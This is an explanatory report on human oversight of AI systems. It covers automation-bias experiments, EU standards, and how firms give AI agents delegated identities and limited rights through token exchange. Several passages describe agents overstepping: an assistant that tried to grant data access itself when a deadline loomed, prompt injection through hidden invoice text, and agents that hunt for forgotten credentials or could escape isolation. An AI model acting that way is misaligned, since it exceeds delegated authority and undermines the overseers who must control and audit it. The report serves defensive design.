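Harmonised standards are to set more concrete requirements. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft, prEN 18229-1, and AESIA's guideline still cites it under that title. They have since split the draft: iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as covering logging alone, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2.

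The draft European standard prEN 18229 now covers human oversight in Part 3 (prEN 18229-3). DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its contents list is closer to an engineering specification than Article 14 is. It separates the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and has another clause for the transition to a safe state. Other clauses cover how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

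Two of the draft standard's headings concern gaps in the table. One covers testing for automation bias, separately from the clause on awareness of it, so the standard could shift compliance somewhat from checklists towards empirical tests. The other covers mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent in biometric identification. Lack of independence was the main weakness of the two-person rule in the calculation above. For the same systems, the draft also lists technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, which is a task for access control.

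CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity for AI systems that bears on Article 15, went out for comment in May 2026. The two bodies have also shortened the procedure for AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive result in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Providers are therefore more likely to have a standard before December 2027, but the first edition could still contain faults that reviewers had found, for instance in the test for automation bias.

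## Reviewers who may overrule the system: what experiments show

Access control can require a reviewer to log in under her own name, let her see each output before it takes effect and give her the right to overrule it, but she may still miss the wrong ones. One cause is automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of. Experiments have found both this bias and the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice without good reason.

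### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyze the reviewer's work using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal, here a wrong output, from noise. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she intervenes when unsure. A reviewer who approves everything and one who rejects everything have opposite response biases, but both have zero sensitivity.

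Suppose the invoice agent prepares 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. The manager catches 60% of the wrong ones, which is 12, and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 12 of her 61 rejections are correct, and 8 wrong payments still go out. Most of her rejections are mistaken because errors are rare, not because she is careless. If 200 of the 1,000 payments had been wrong, the same manager would have caught 120 and wrongly rejected 40, so three-quarters of her rejections would have been correct.

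Whether the reviewer helps depends on how much harm a mistaken rejection does. If it only delays a payment by a day, stopping 12 wrong payments may justify 49 delays. But some reviewers replace the system's decision with their own. If each mistaken intervention turned a right decision into a wrong one, the 49 new errors and the 8 missed ones would add up to 57, compared with 20 without review. If all errors are equally harmful, such a reviewer helps only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about 1.2% of the right outputs.

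*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives formulas for sensitivity and response bias. Let H be the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrules and F the share of right outputs she overrules. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and response bias is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. Z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.95) is about 1.64. The manager's d′ is about 1.9 and her c is about 0.7. A positive c means she leans towards leaving outputs alone.

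Suppose her boss tells her to be stricter, and she catches 80% of the wrong payments. If her sensitivity has not changed, she will also reject about 15% of the right ones, or roughly 140, and only one intervention in ten will be justified. To catch 80% while still rejecting only 5% of the right payments, she would need a d′ of about 2.5. Extra suspicion can't raise her d′, so she would need more skill or better information, such as a display of the supplier's previous bank account.

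Benk and Miller used these measures in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading cues. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had the tools but no recommendation. The researchers set the AI to be right 70% of the time.

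The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. Their c, which is lower the more readily people see a theme, was below the control group's by 0.19 with the recommendation alone and by 0.34 when an explanation came with it. Without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not significant. The result shows that advice can change what people accept as sufficient evidence, which an organisation would miss if it tracked only accuracy. It does not show that people approved more AI errors, because c did not measure readiness to overrule the AI in this experiment. Benk and Miller add that experts are just as susceptible, but they tested lay people with differing knowledge of the task, so the claim needs a test with professionals.

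All of these calculations assume that someone knows which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a case where that is doubtful. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's chosen measure, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer or her supervisor often has to decide whether the result is really unfair. If the overseer lets it stand, it is hard to prove that automation bias influenced her, because her own judgment could have led to the same decision.

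### Doctors who receive flawed advice

Tests in medicine are cleaner because researchers can write cases with known diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

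Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was probably greater. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

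The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Because both groups had taken the course, the result shows only that 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians from plausible mistakes, not that training is useless.

### Recruiters and lenders who may ignore the advice

A much larger experiment found the opposite failing. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it mainly from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay a lender whose loan had tripled in value.

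The researchers then trained models to predict how each applicant would perform. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left both out. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of them worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

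The professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades clearly differed, and they followed the generic model as often as the fair one. The advice still influenced them. Those who worked without advice favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the professionals still favoured Germans but not women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

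Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion. The professionals overruled the system often but not selectively, so they did not remove its bias. An auditor who saw only how often they disagreed with the AI might have thought they were vigilant overseers. A high rate of agreement is just as ambiguous. Police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That would be the right rate if the recommendations were correct 95% of the time.

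The set-up made good oversight difficult. The professionals knew six facts about each applicant, so they had few grounds for correcting a prediction. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout, so an overseer who corrected for the generic model's bias could lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether they had been right.

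In other hiring experiments, people have followed biased advice more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but participants' choices tended to reflect the bias in the advice.

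### Radiologists who improved with explanations

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists received diagnostic advice from GPT-4, and the researchers left its errors and fabrications in to imitate routine use. One group saw the standard answer, another a list of possible diagnoses, and a third a step-by-step argument for the recommendation. With the step-by-step argument, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the standard answer. The standard answer therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points compared with no AI.

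A radiologist can compare each step of such an argument with the scan and may find the wrong step. The professionals in the hiring experiment also saw an explanation, plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, but had nothing to check it against. This may explain much of the difference, though no single experiment has compared the two situations.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails. At the second, the person detects its errors. The third is synergy, where person and system together do better than either would alone. The radiologists did better than radiologists without AI, but to show synergy they would also have to do better than GPT-4 alone.

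### Twelve assumptions that often fail

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases from outside the laboratory. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers flawed and gives an example of each.

| Assumption | An example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
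| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a reoffending score that was only advisory |
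| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam grades had no power to change how the regulator applied its algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have adequate means to override the system | Polish job advisers had the right to override a profiling system but often could not use it |
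| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
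| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme passed debt notices without proper review, under pressure to process many |

Access control is most relevant to the assumptions that reviewers have the authority and the means to override the system, but even there it can fall short. The Polish advisers had the formal right to change how the system classified a job seeker. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An access matrix would have correctly listed the advisers' right to override without showing these obstacles, though a log would at least have shown how seldom the advisers in each office used it.

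The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often each assumption fails. Some, such as the Boeing crashes, also had causes other than poor oversight.

### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

If overseers often fail, requiring them may do harm. Green (2021) makes this argument about governments, based on a survey of 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. Green first argues from empirical evidence that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Green then argues that promising human review anyway makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing its problems. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

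Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

One reply to Green's argument is that its first, empirical step is too sweeping. Sterz and colleagues find that the research is mixed. On some tasks, for example, people make more accurate decisions when they have to choose from a set of answers the system proposes. The radiology result is also evidence against the general claim that reviewers cannot benefit from AI advice. This reply weakens the first step but supports the proposed remedy, because if oversight works only under some conditions, an agency should have to show that its own arrangement meets them.

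Others reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles for a human in the loop. These include improving accuracy and making the system more resilient, for instance by limiting the harm from bad outcomes. A case worker who misses a wrong benefit decision may still be able to reverse it when the family complains. But an organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly so that someone is accountable does what Green warns about. The EDPS likewise says organisations should not use overseers as scapegoats, and should ask why a controller faced so many alerts before asking why she missed one.

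Green's argument is also weaker against a law that treats oversight as one safeguard among several, as the AI Act does. The reviewer's presence could still reassure a hospital or benefits office too easily, and the best protection is to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks, citing earlier work on AI-assisted radiology. Software can enforce the order by hiding the output until the reviewer enters a decision, but it cannot prevent a hasty guess. Benk and Miller tested a more drastic version in which people never saw a recommendation. Participants kept about the same standard of evidence as people without AI, but they were no more accurate. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain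 recommendation, a difference of more than five hours over 1,000 decisions.

A second remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases. In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she caught them. Unlike the "forced error" mode in the Spanish guideline, it runs during live work. There, planted errors counteract the loss of vigilance that occurs when real errors are rare. If the invoice firm added 30 false invoices to its 1,000 payments, the share of wrong ones would rise from 2% to almost 5%, and the firm could estimate the manager's detection rate from the 30 it knew about. The false invoices would need a mark, hidden from the manager, so that the payment program could refuse them even if she approved them. The EDPS recommends the technique but gives no figures for how much it improves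 detection.

The evidence is better for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. It was similar in design to the 2025 trial and used ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnosis than the other half, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or quite large. Because these physicians saw both kinds of information, the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

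The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. If all three shared ChatGPT's mistake, a physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could mislead her. A hospital that adopted such a warning would need to test it on errors that several models make, not only on errors that researchers planted.

Training can also include examples of system failure, and the EDPS cites research in which people who encountered them in training showed less automation bias afterwards. It recommends teaching operators how to respond to the most common failures and whether to watch more for false alarms or for missed cases. That choice depends on the harm each error does, since blocking a legitimate payment annoys a bank customer, but a patient whose breast cancer is missed may die. In signal detection terms, teaching reviewers which error to watch for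 sets their response bias but does not improve their sensitivity.

Workload and job design have the least experimental support, although they may matter a lot to someone who reviews outputs all day. The EDPS recommends enough time for each review, stable working conditions and protection for people who overrule the system. When there are too many outputs to check them all, it describes reviewing a sample, with more checks on risky or low-confidence cases. Sampling leaves more time for each case, but the reviewer usually finds an error only after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review.

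In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear description of their role, insight into how the AI had reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers.

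Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designing the reviewer's interface. The workshops were meant to develop ideas and did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught. A reviewer who concentrates on borderline grades may enjoy the work more but still miss a badly wrong grade that the system gave with high confidence, so an organisation that makes this change should compare error detection rates before and after.

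## Delegated authority for AI agents in companies

A careful reviewer can judge the invoice agent's payments one by one, but when a payment turns out to be wrong, the firm also has to find out who or what made it. This is easy if the agent has its own row in the access matrix and its own secret key. In many companies, however, an employee gives the agent his password, and the agent then works under his name.

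### An agent with a borrowed account

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, describes people giving agents their own credentials as a common pattern. Suppose an AI agent prepares a firm's invoice payments and a manager must approve them. Before going on holiday, the manager gives the agent her password so that it can handle the payments waiting for her. The agent can now approve payments it has prepared, but the log will show that the agent prepared them and the manager approved them, as the rules require.

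An entry such as "approved by manager, 10:42" could mean that the manager approved the payment herself, that the agent approved it on her instructions, or that the agent approved it because of a hidden line in an invoice. If she denies approving it, the firm can't prove that she did, so she could blame the agent for a payment she approved. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST gives financial transactions and the sharing of health information as examples of fields that need it. The overseer also can't block the agent's approvals without locking the manager out.

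According to Enterprise Security Tech, government cybersecurity agencies have warned in their guidance that a hijacked agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit log.

An agent can also borrow access without anyone giving it a password. An agent installed on an employee's computer often runs under the employee's user account and can do whatever the employee can do there. Other agents carry an API key, a long-lived secret string that gives anyone who presents it access to a service. The key does not prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

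### The confused deputy

A separate password would not help if the firm gave the agent's account too many rights. Suppose the agent could approve payments as well as prepare them. The clerk, who has no right to approve anything, could ask the agent to approve a payment. The payment program would check only the agent's rights and send the money.

The confused deputy problem occurs when a program uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user couldn't have done this himself, but the compiler had no way to determine which of its rights it was supposed to use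 for him.

Language models make such confusion more likely, because a sentence can change what they do. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a deputy can overstep even when nobody has attacked it or told it to.

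The usual remedy is to include in each request the identity of the person the agent is acting for, so that the program receiving it can check both the person's rights and the agent's. The agent then cannot do anything that person could not, even if its own rights are broader.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST proposed a project to show companies how to manage the identity and authorization of AI agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes guides to them. The concept paper suggests demonstrating three uses: assistants for office staff, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and deploy software. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.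 A firm's own invoice agent would be in scope, but a supplier's agent that contacts the firm about a late payment would not.

The project has five areas of interest. Access systems should distinguish agents from people, grant and enforce an agent's rights, link the agent to the user who delegated those rights, and record what the agent did under its own identity. The fifth area is tracking where prompts and data came from, so that a decision about an action can consider their source. For example, the payment program could treat an account number from the verified supplier list differently from one the agent found in an email.

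Most of the standards on the project's list are older than today's agents. The central one is OAuth, which lets a program use part of someone's account without the password, as when a calendar app reads a user's email. An authorisation server issues the program a token, a digital pass that other programs can check. OpenID Connect adds information about who signed in. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM creates and removes identities across many systems at once, so the firm could retire an agent everywhere in one step. Next Generation Access Control is a way of writing policies that can change in response to events such as an alarm. The newest item is the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call tools, and it relies on OAuth.

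Booth and colleagues put the harder questions to the public. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how it might convey its intent, and how to tie an approval to the human who gave it. Another question is how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds, which is a more realistic aim than preventing every injection.

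The public comment period ended on 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on them in its August post to argue that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents: shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad rights and too many requests for human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

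Ten design tenets followed on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). They cover consumers as well as companies. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the tenets give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, the distinction at issue with Vuppala's assistant. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The project's planned final product, a practice guide with working examples, has not yet appeared.

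NIST is also adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adjusts them and adds guidance. For instance, it could take the general control on least privilege and specify that an agent's rights end with its task. NIST announced the series in August 2025 and planned separate overlays for single agents and for several agents working together. As of July 2026, it had not yet published its reports on the threats in multi-agent systems. Overlays specify which controls an organisation should apply, while the practice guide is meant to show how to build them.

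### Ten principles from a meeting in Singapore

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to two reports by a wider group of researchers, AI developers and government institutes. The first is a consensus report on research priorities. Its companion, on managing the risks of agents, contains a similar list, with ten principles grouped by the stage of an agent's life at which they matter most.

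| Stage | Principle | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent has only the rights its current task needs |
| Design and development | Traceable identity | People can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authority |
| Design and development | Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | The tests before release suit the agent's autonomy and the setting |
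| Testing and deployment | Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| Testing and deployment | Multi-agent stability | Failures do not spread or build up among agents that interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Continuous checks detect and contain behaviour outside set limits |
| Operation and monitoring | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect or stop the agent, and it cannot tamper with the means |
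| Operation and monitoring | Legibility | People can follow the agent's reasoning and decisions |
| Operation and monitoring | Human oversight | People review high-stakes and irreversible actions |

Some of the principles are more ready for use than others. The companion report finds the strongest agreement, and the most existing technical practice, at the design stage. The three design-stage principles come from security engineering, whose practitioners have had decades to develop tools for them. Multi-agent systems are still largely a research subject. Much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, so it shows what tools exist better than how well they work.

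To apply least privilege, the Singapore group wants an agent's rights to change with its task and to grow only when someone explicitly authorises it. The agent should also run in isolation from the rest of the computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that this isolation must cover both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out confidential data, and one with free access to system files could alter them to escape its confinement.

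An agent's developer alone can't guarantee that it runs with least privilege. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people install themselves. Huawei's cloud division has warned that, without isolation, it runs directly on the machine with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the machine. Least privilege then depends on the person who installs the agent, who may not take the time to restrict it.

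Traceable identity gives each agent a unique identifier and its own credentials. The credentials are limited in scope and time, and the agent can't pass them on. Other parties can then check who they are dealing with, investigators can attribute an action afterwards, and an overseer can stop the right agent. Google Cloud binds an agent's credentials to the environment the agent runs in, so someone who steals them can't use them elsewhere.

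It is less clear what counts as the same agent. Some systems create an agent for one small task and delete it minutes later, which makes permanent credentials impractical. Other agents keep running after the session in which a person authorised them. If the clerk goes home at five and the invoice agent works until eight, the firm needs a rule on whether his authorisation has expired. If the firm replaces the language model behind the agent, the agent keeps its name but might behave differently, so the Singapore group suggests verifying its credentials again.

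Auditing an agent requires a record of its inputs, its tool calls with exact parameters, and the results. The companion report also proposes keeping traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These traces are weaker evidence than records of tool calls because the model produces them itself, while the payment program can record a tool call independently. Detailed logs are also a new target for thieves because they contain bank details and customers' messages, so they need their own access control. OpenAI has proposed a ledger in which users can look up what an agent did for them. Users then don't have to approve each step, but they may discover a mistake only after it has taken effect.

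### One payment, from sign-in to log entry

The invoice firm can apply these three principles to a payment using two existing OAuth extensions. Both are published as Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series that contains most internet technical standards. RFC 8693 defines token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. RFC 9396 defines rich authorization requests, which describe a right in detail. Biometric Update's article on the eager assistant recommends both.

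The firm first has to change its access matrix. It withdraws the agent's standing right to prepare any payment and instead gives the clerk the right to have payments prepared for invoices he has filed. The clerk passes this right on to the agent for one invoice at a time.

A clerk signs in and files an invoice for €4,800 of office paper. He enters the amount, chooses the supplier from the verified list and starts the agent. His sign-in has produced a token that identifies him, but the token alone does not authorize the agent to do anything.

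The agent reads the invoice and requests permission from the firm's authorisation server to prepare the payment. Under RFC 8693, the request contains a "subject token", which identifies the clerk for whom the agent is acting, and an "actor token", which identifies the agent. The agent also includes the kind of action, the payee's account and the amount, as RFC 9396 provides. The server compares these details with what the clerk entered and with the verified list. If hidden text in the invoice has caused the agent to request a different account, the server refuses. Without this comparison, the agent could set its own limits, which would give no protection.

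If everything matches, the server issues a new token. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value in this case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The firm's authorisation server | Names the issuer |
| `sub` | clerk-17 | Names the person for whom the agent acts |
| `act`, containing `sub` | invoice-agent-3 | Names the agent that is acting |
| `aud` | The payment program | Names the only program that should accept the token |
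| `exp` | Five minutes after issue | Ends the token's validity |
| `jti` | 8f31 | Gives the token a serial number |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's key | Ties the token to a key that only the agent holds |
| `authorization_details`: `type` | supplier_payment | States the kind of right |
| `authorization_details`: `actions` | prepare | States the permitted operation |
| `authorization_details`: `instructedAmount` | EUR 4,800.00 | Fixes the amount |
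| `authorization_details`: `creditorAccount` | The supplier's account number | Fixes the payee |

The `act` field distinguishes delegation from impersonation, and RFC 8693 permits both. If the agent sends only the clerk's token and the server allows it, the new token can name the clerk alone, as if the agent had borrowed the clerk's account. A company that buys a product with "token exchange" therefore needs to check whether it supports delegation or only impersonation.

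Ordinary OAuth tokens describe rights with short labels called scopes. A scope such as "payments" would let an agent prepare a payment of any size to anyone. Under RFC 9396, a token can instead include amount and account fields that limit the agent to a single payment. The standard largely leaves the details of a right to whoever runs the service.

The agent sends its tool call and the token to the payment program. The program checks that the server's signature is valid, the token has not expired and the agent holds the key, and then compares the call with the token. It rejects a request for €48,000 or a request to approve the payment. The program also records the token's serial number so that it accepts the token only once. If the connection breaks and the agent sends the same request again, the program returns the number of the existing payment instead of creating a second one.

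Next, the payment program requests the manager's approval. It shows her the payee, account and amount from its own records, not the agent's summary. She confirms with a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone or computer that works only after she unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. The agent can't produce this confirmation, even if it has her password or can click buttons on her screen. The program stores the details she saw with the proof of her approval, so her approval can't be reused for a different payment. These steps don't ensure that she reads the request carefully.

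Before it sends the money, the program checks that the manager still has the authority to approve and that nothing in the payment has changed. It then completes the log entry:

- Payment 5102, EUR 4,800.00, to the paper supplier's account
- Requested for clerk-17, prepared by invoice-agent-3 under token 8f31
- Approved by manager-4 with her passkey at 11:05
- Sent at 11:06, accepted by the bank

The agent can't edit this entry, and the program logs refused requests the same way. If the supplier's account number changes next month and someone asks who paid the old account, the overseer can find all three parties in a minute.

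### What a valid token leaves open

The record establishes who acted, for whom and within what limit, provided that the server is trustworthy and the keys are secure. It also prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem, because the agent can't use rights the clerk didn't pass on. The firm still has to decide which rights the clerk may pass on, since the two standards don't specify this.

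With a general assistant, even the user's request may not show which rights the task needs. If the clerk asks it to "sort out the dispute with the paper supplier", the assistant may have to read emails, look up the contract, compare delivery notes and perhaps cancel an order, and what it finds at each step determines the next. The firm can grant all these rights at the start, which gives the assistant far more than it needs for most of the task, or grant them one at a time, which requires someone to decide each time. NIST warns that an agent may also look for other routes to its goal and find forgotten credentials that give it more rights than anyone intended.

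Officials who use these systems disagree about how many of those decisions people can make. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture says he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. But he doubts that agencies have the staff to keep a person involved at every step, and prefers restricted rights with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insists that a human always be in the loop. The two positions are compatible for the invoice agent, because the firm can fix the agent's rights in advance and keep a manager to handle approvals. They conflict for the general assistant, which may need a new right at every step.

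Another gap concerns data that becomes sensitive only in combination. An assistant might have permission to read a firm's invoices, directors' calendars and travel bookings. A lawyer's bill, a series of meetings and two flights to the same city could together reveal that the firm is about to buy a competitor. The employee using the assistant might be allowed to see each file, but the planned purchase is meant for the board. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of such a combined answer and whether the user may see it.

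An access check can't control how an agent combines information from different files, because it checks one file at a time and the combining happens inside the model. Finance partly solves this problem with rules that bar an adviser who has read one client's files from reading a competitor's. A firm could write similar rules for agents, but they would cover only the combinations someone has thought of, and an assistant that searches hundreds of files in a minute will find others.

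Chains of agents weaken the record as well. Suppose the invoice agent passes part of its work to a second agent, which calls a third. RFC 8693 can represent this by nesting `act` fields, so that the token lists all the agents in order. But the standard requires the receiving program to base its decision only on the person, the current agent and the token's other main fields. An investigator can see afterwards that an unreliable agent handled the task earlier in the chain, but a program that follows the standard can't refuse the request for that reason.

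Rights should also shrink each time one agent delegates to another. The newer Transaction Tokens specification is meant to help by carrying the original authorisation along the whole chain, but NIST describes it as work in progress. Smaller rights can still add up, as they did when the agent split one bill into five payments. If an agent with a budget of €4,800 gives each of three helpers a limit of €2,000, together they can spend €6,000. A running total is harder to keep here because the helpers may belong to different companies with separate authorisation servers.

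Tokens also don't guarantee that a permitted payment is correct, because a token records what the clerk authorised, which may differ from what he wanted. If he expects the agent to subtract a credit note for last month's damaged delivery and the agent doesn't find it, the full €4,800 still matches the token, and the firm pays for paper it sent back.

A further field could state the payment's purpose, such as "pay the balance owed for March". The payment program could store this but couldn't check whether €4,800 was the balance. Asking the agent to explain its plan before acting might expose an obvious misunderstanding, but an agent that has misread the task will sincerely explain the wrong plan, and one that follows a thief's instructions may give a false reason. For this payment, the firm could let the program look up open credit notes and subtract them. No such rule exists for the dispute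 with the supplier, and only someone who knows what the clerk wanted can judge whether the assistant achieved it.

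## Permission prompts in commercial agents

When nobody can list in advance every right a task will need, as in the supplier dispute, most commercial agents request permission during the task. Before certain tool calls, the agent stops, shows its user what it is about to do and waits for an answer.

The harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, can stop a tool call before it runs. When the model issues a call to delete a folder, for example, the harness checks the call against its rules to determine whether to allow it, refuse it or refer it to the user. To refer a call, the harness holds it and displays a prompt. The deletion goes ahead if the user approves. Otherwise, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and can try something else.

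When a developer approves a permission prompt, she makes an access decision, because she gives the agent a right, sometimes for one call and sometimes permanently. She is also exercising oversight, because she is supposed to judge whether deleting the folder is a good idea. The harness can enforce the access decision, but it can't make her judge carefully. In the invoice firm, the clerk delegates the right and the manager judges the payment. A developer using a coding agent usually does both, and she is also the person who most wants the task finished.

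### The choices and what the user sees

The narrowest permission a user can give is for a single tool call. Many products also let the user allow the same kind of call for the rest of the session, always allow it, or block it. Some let a second model decide instead of the user.

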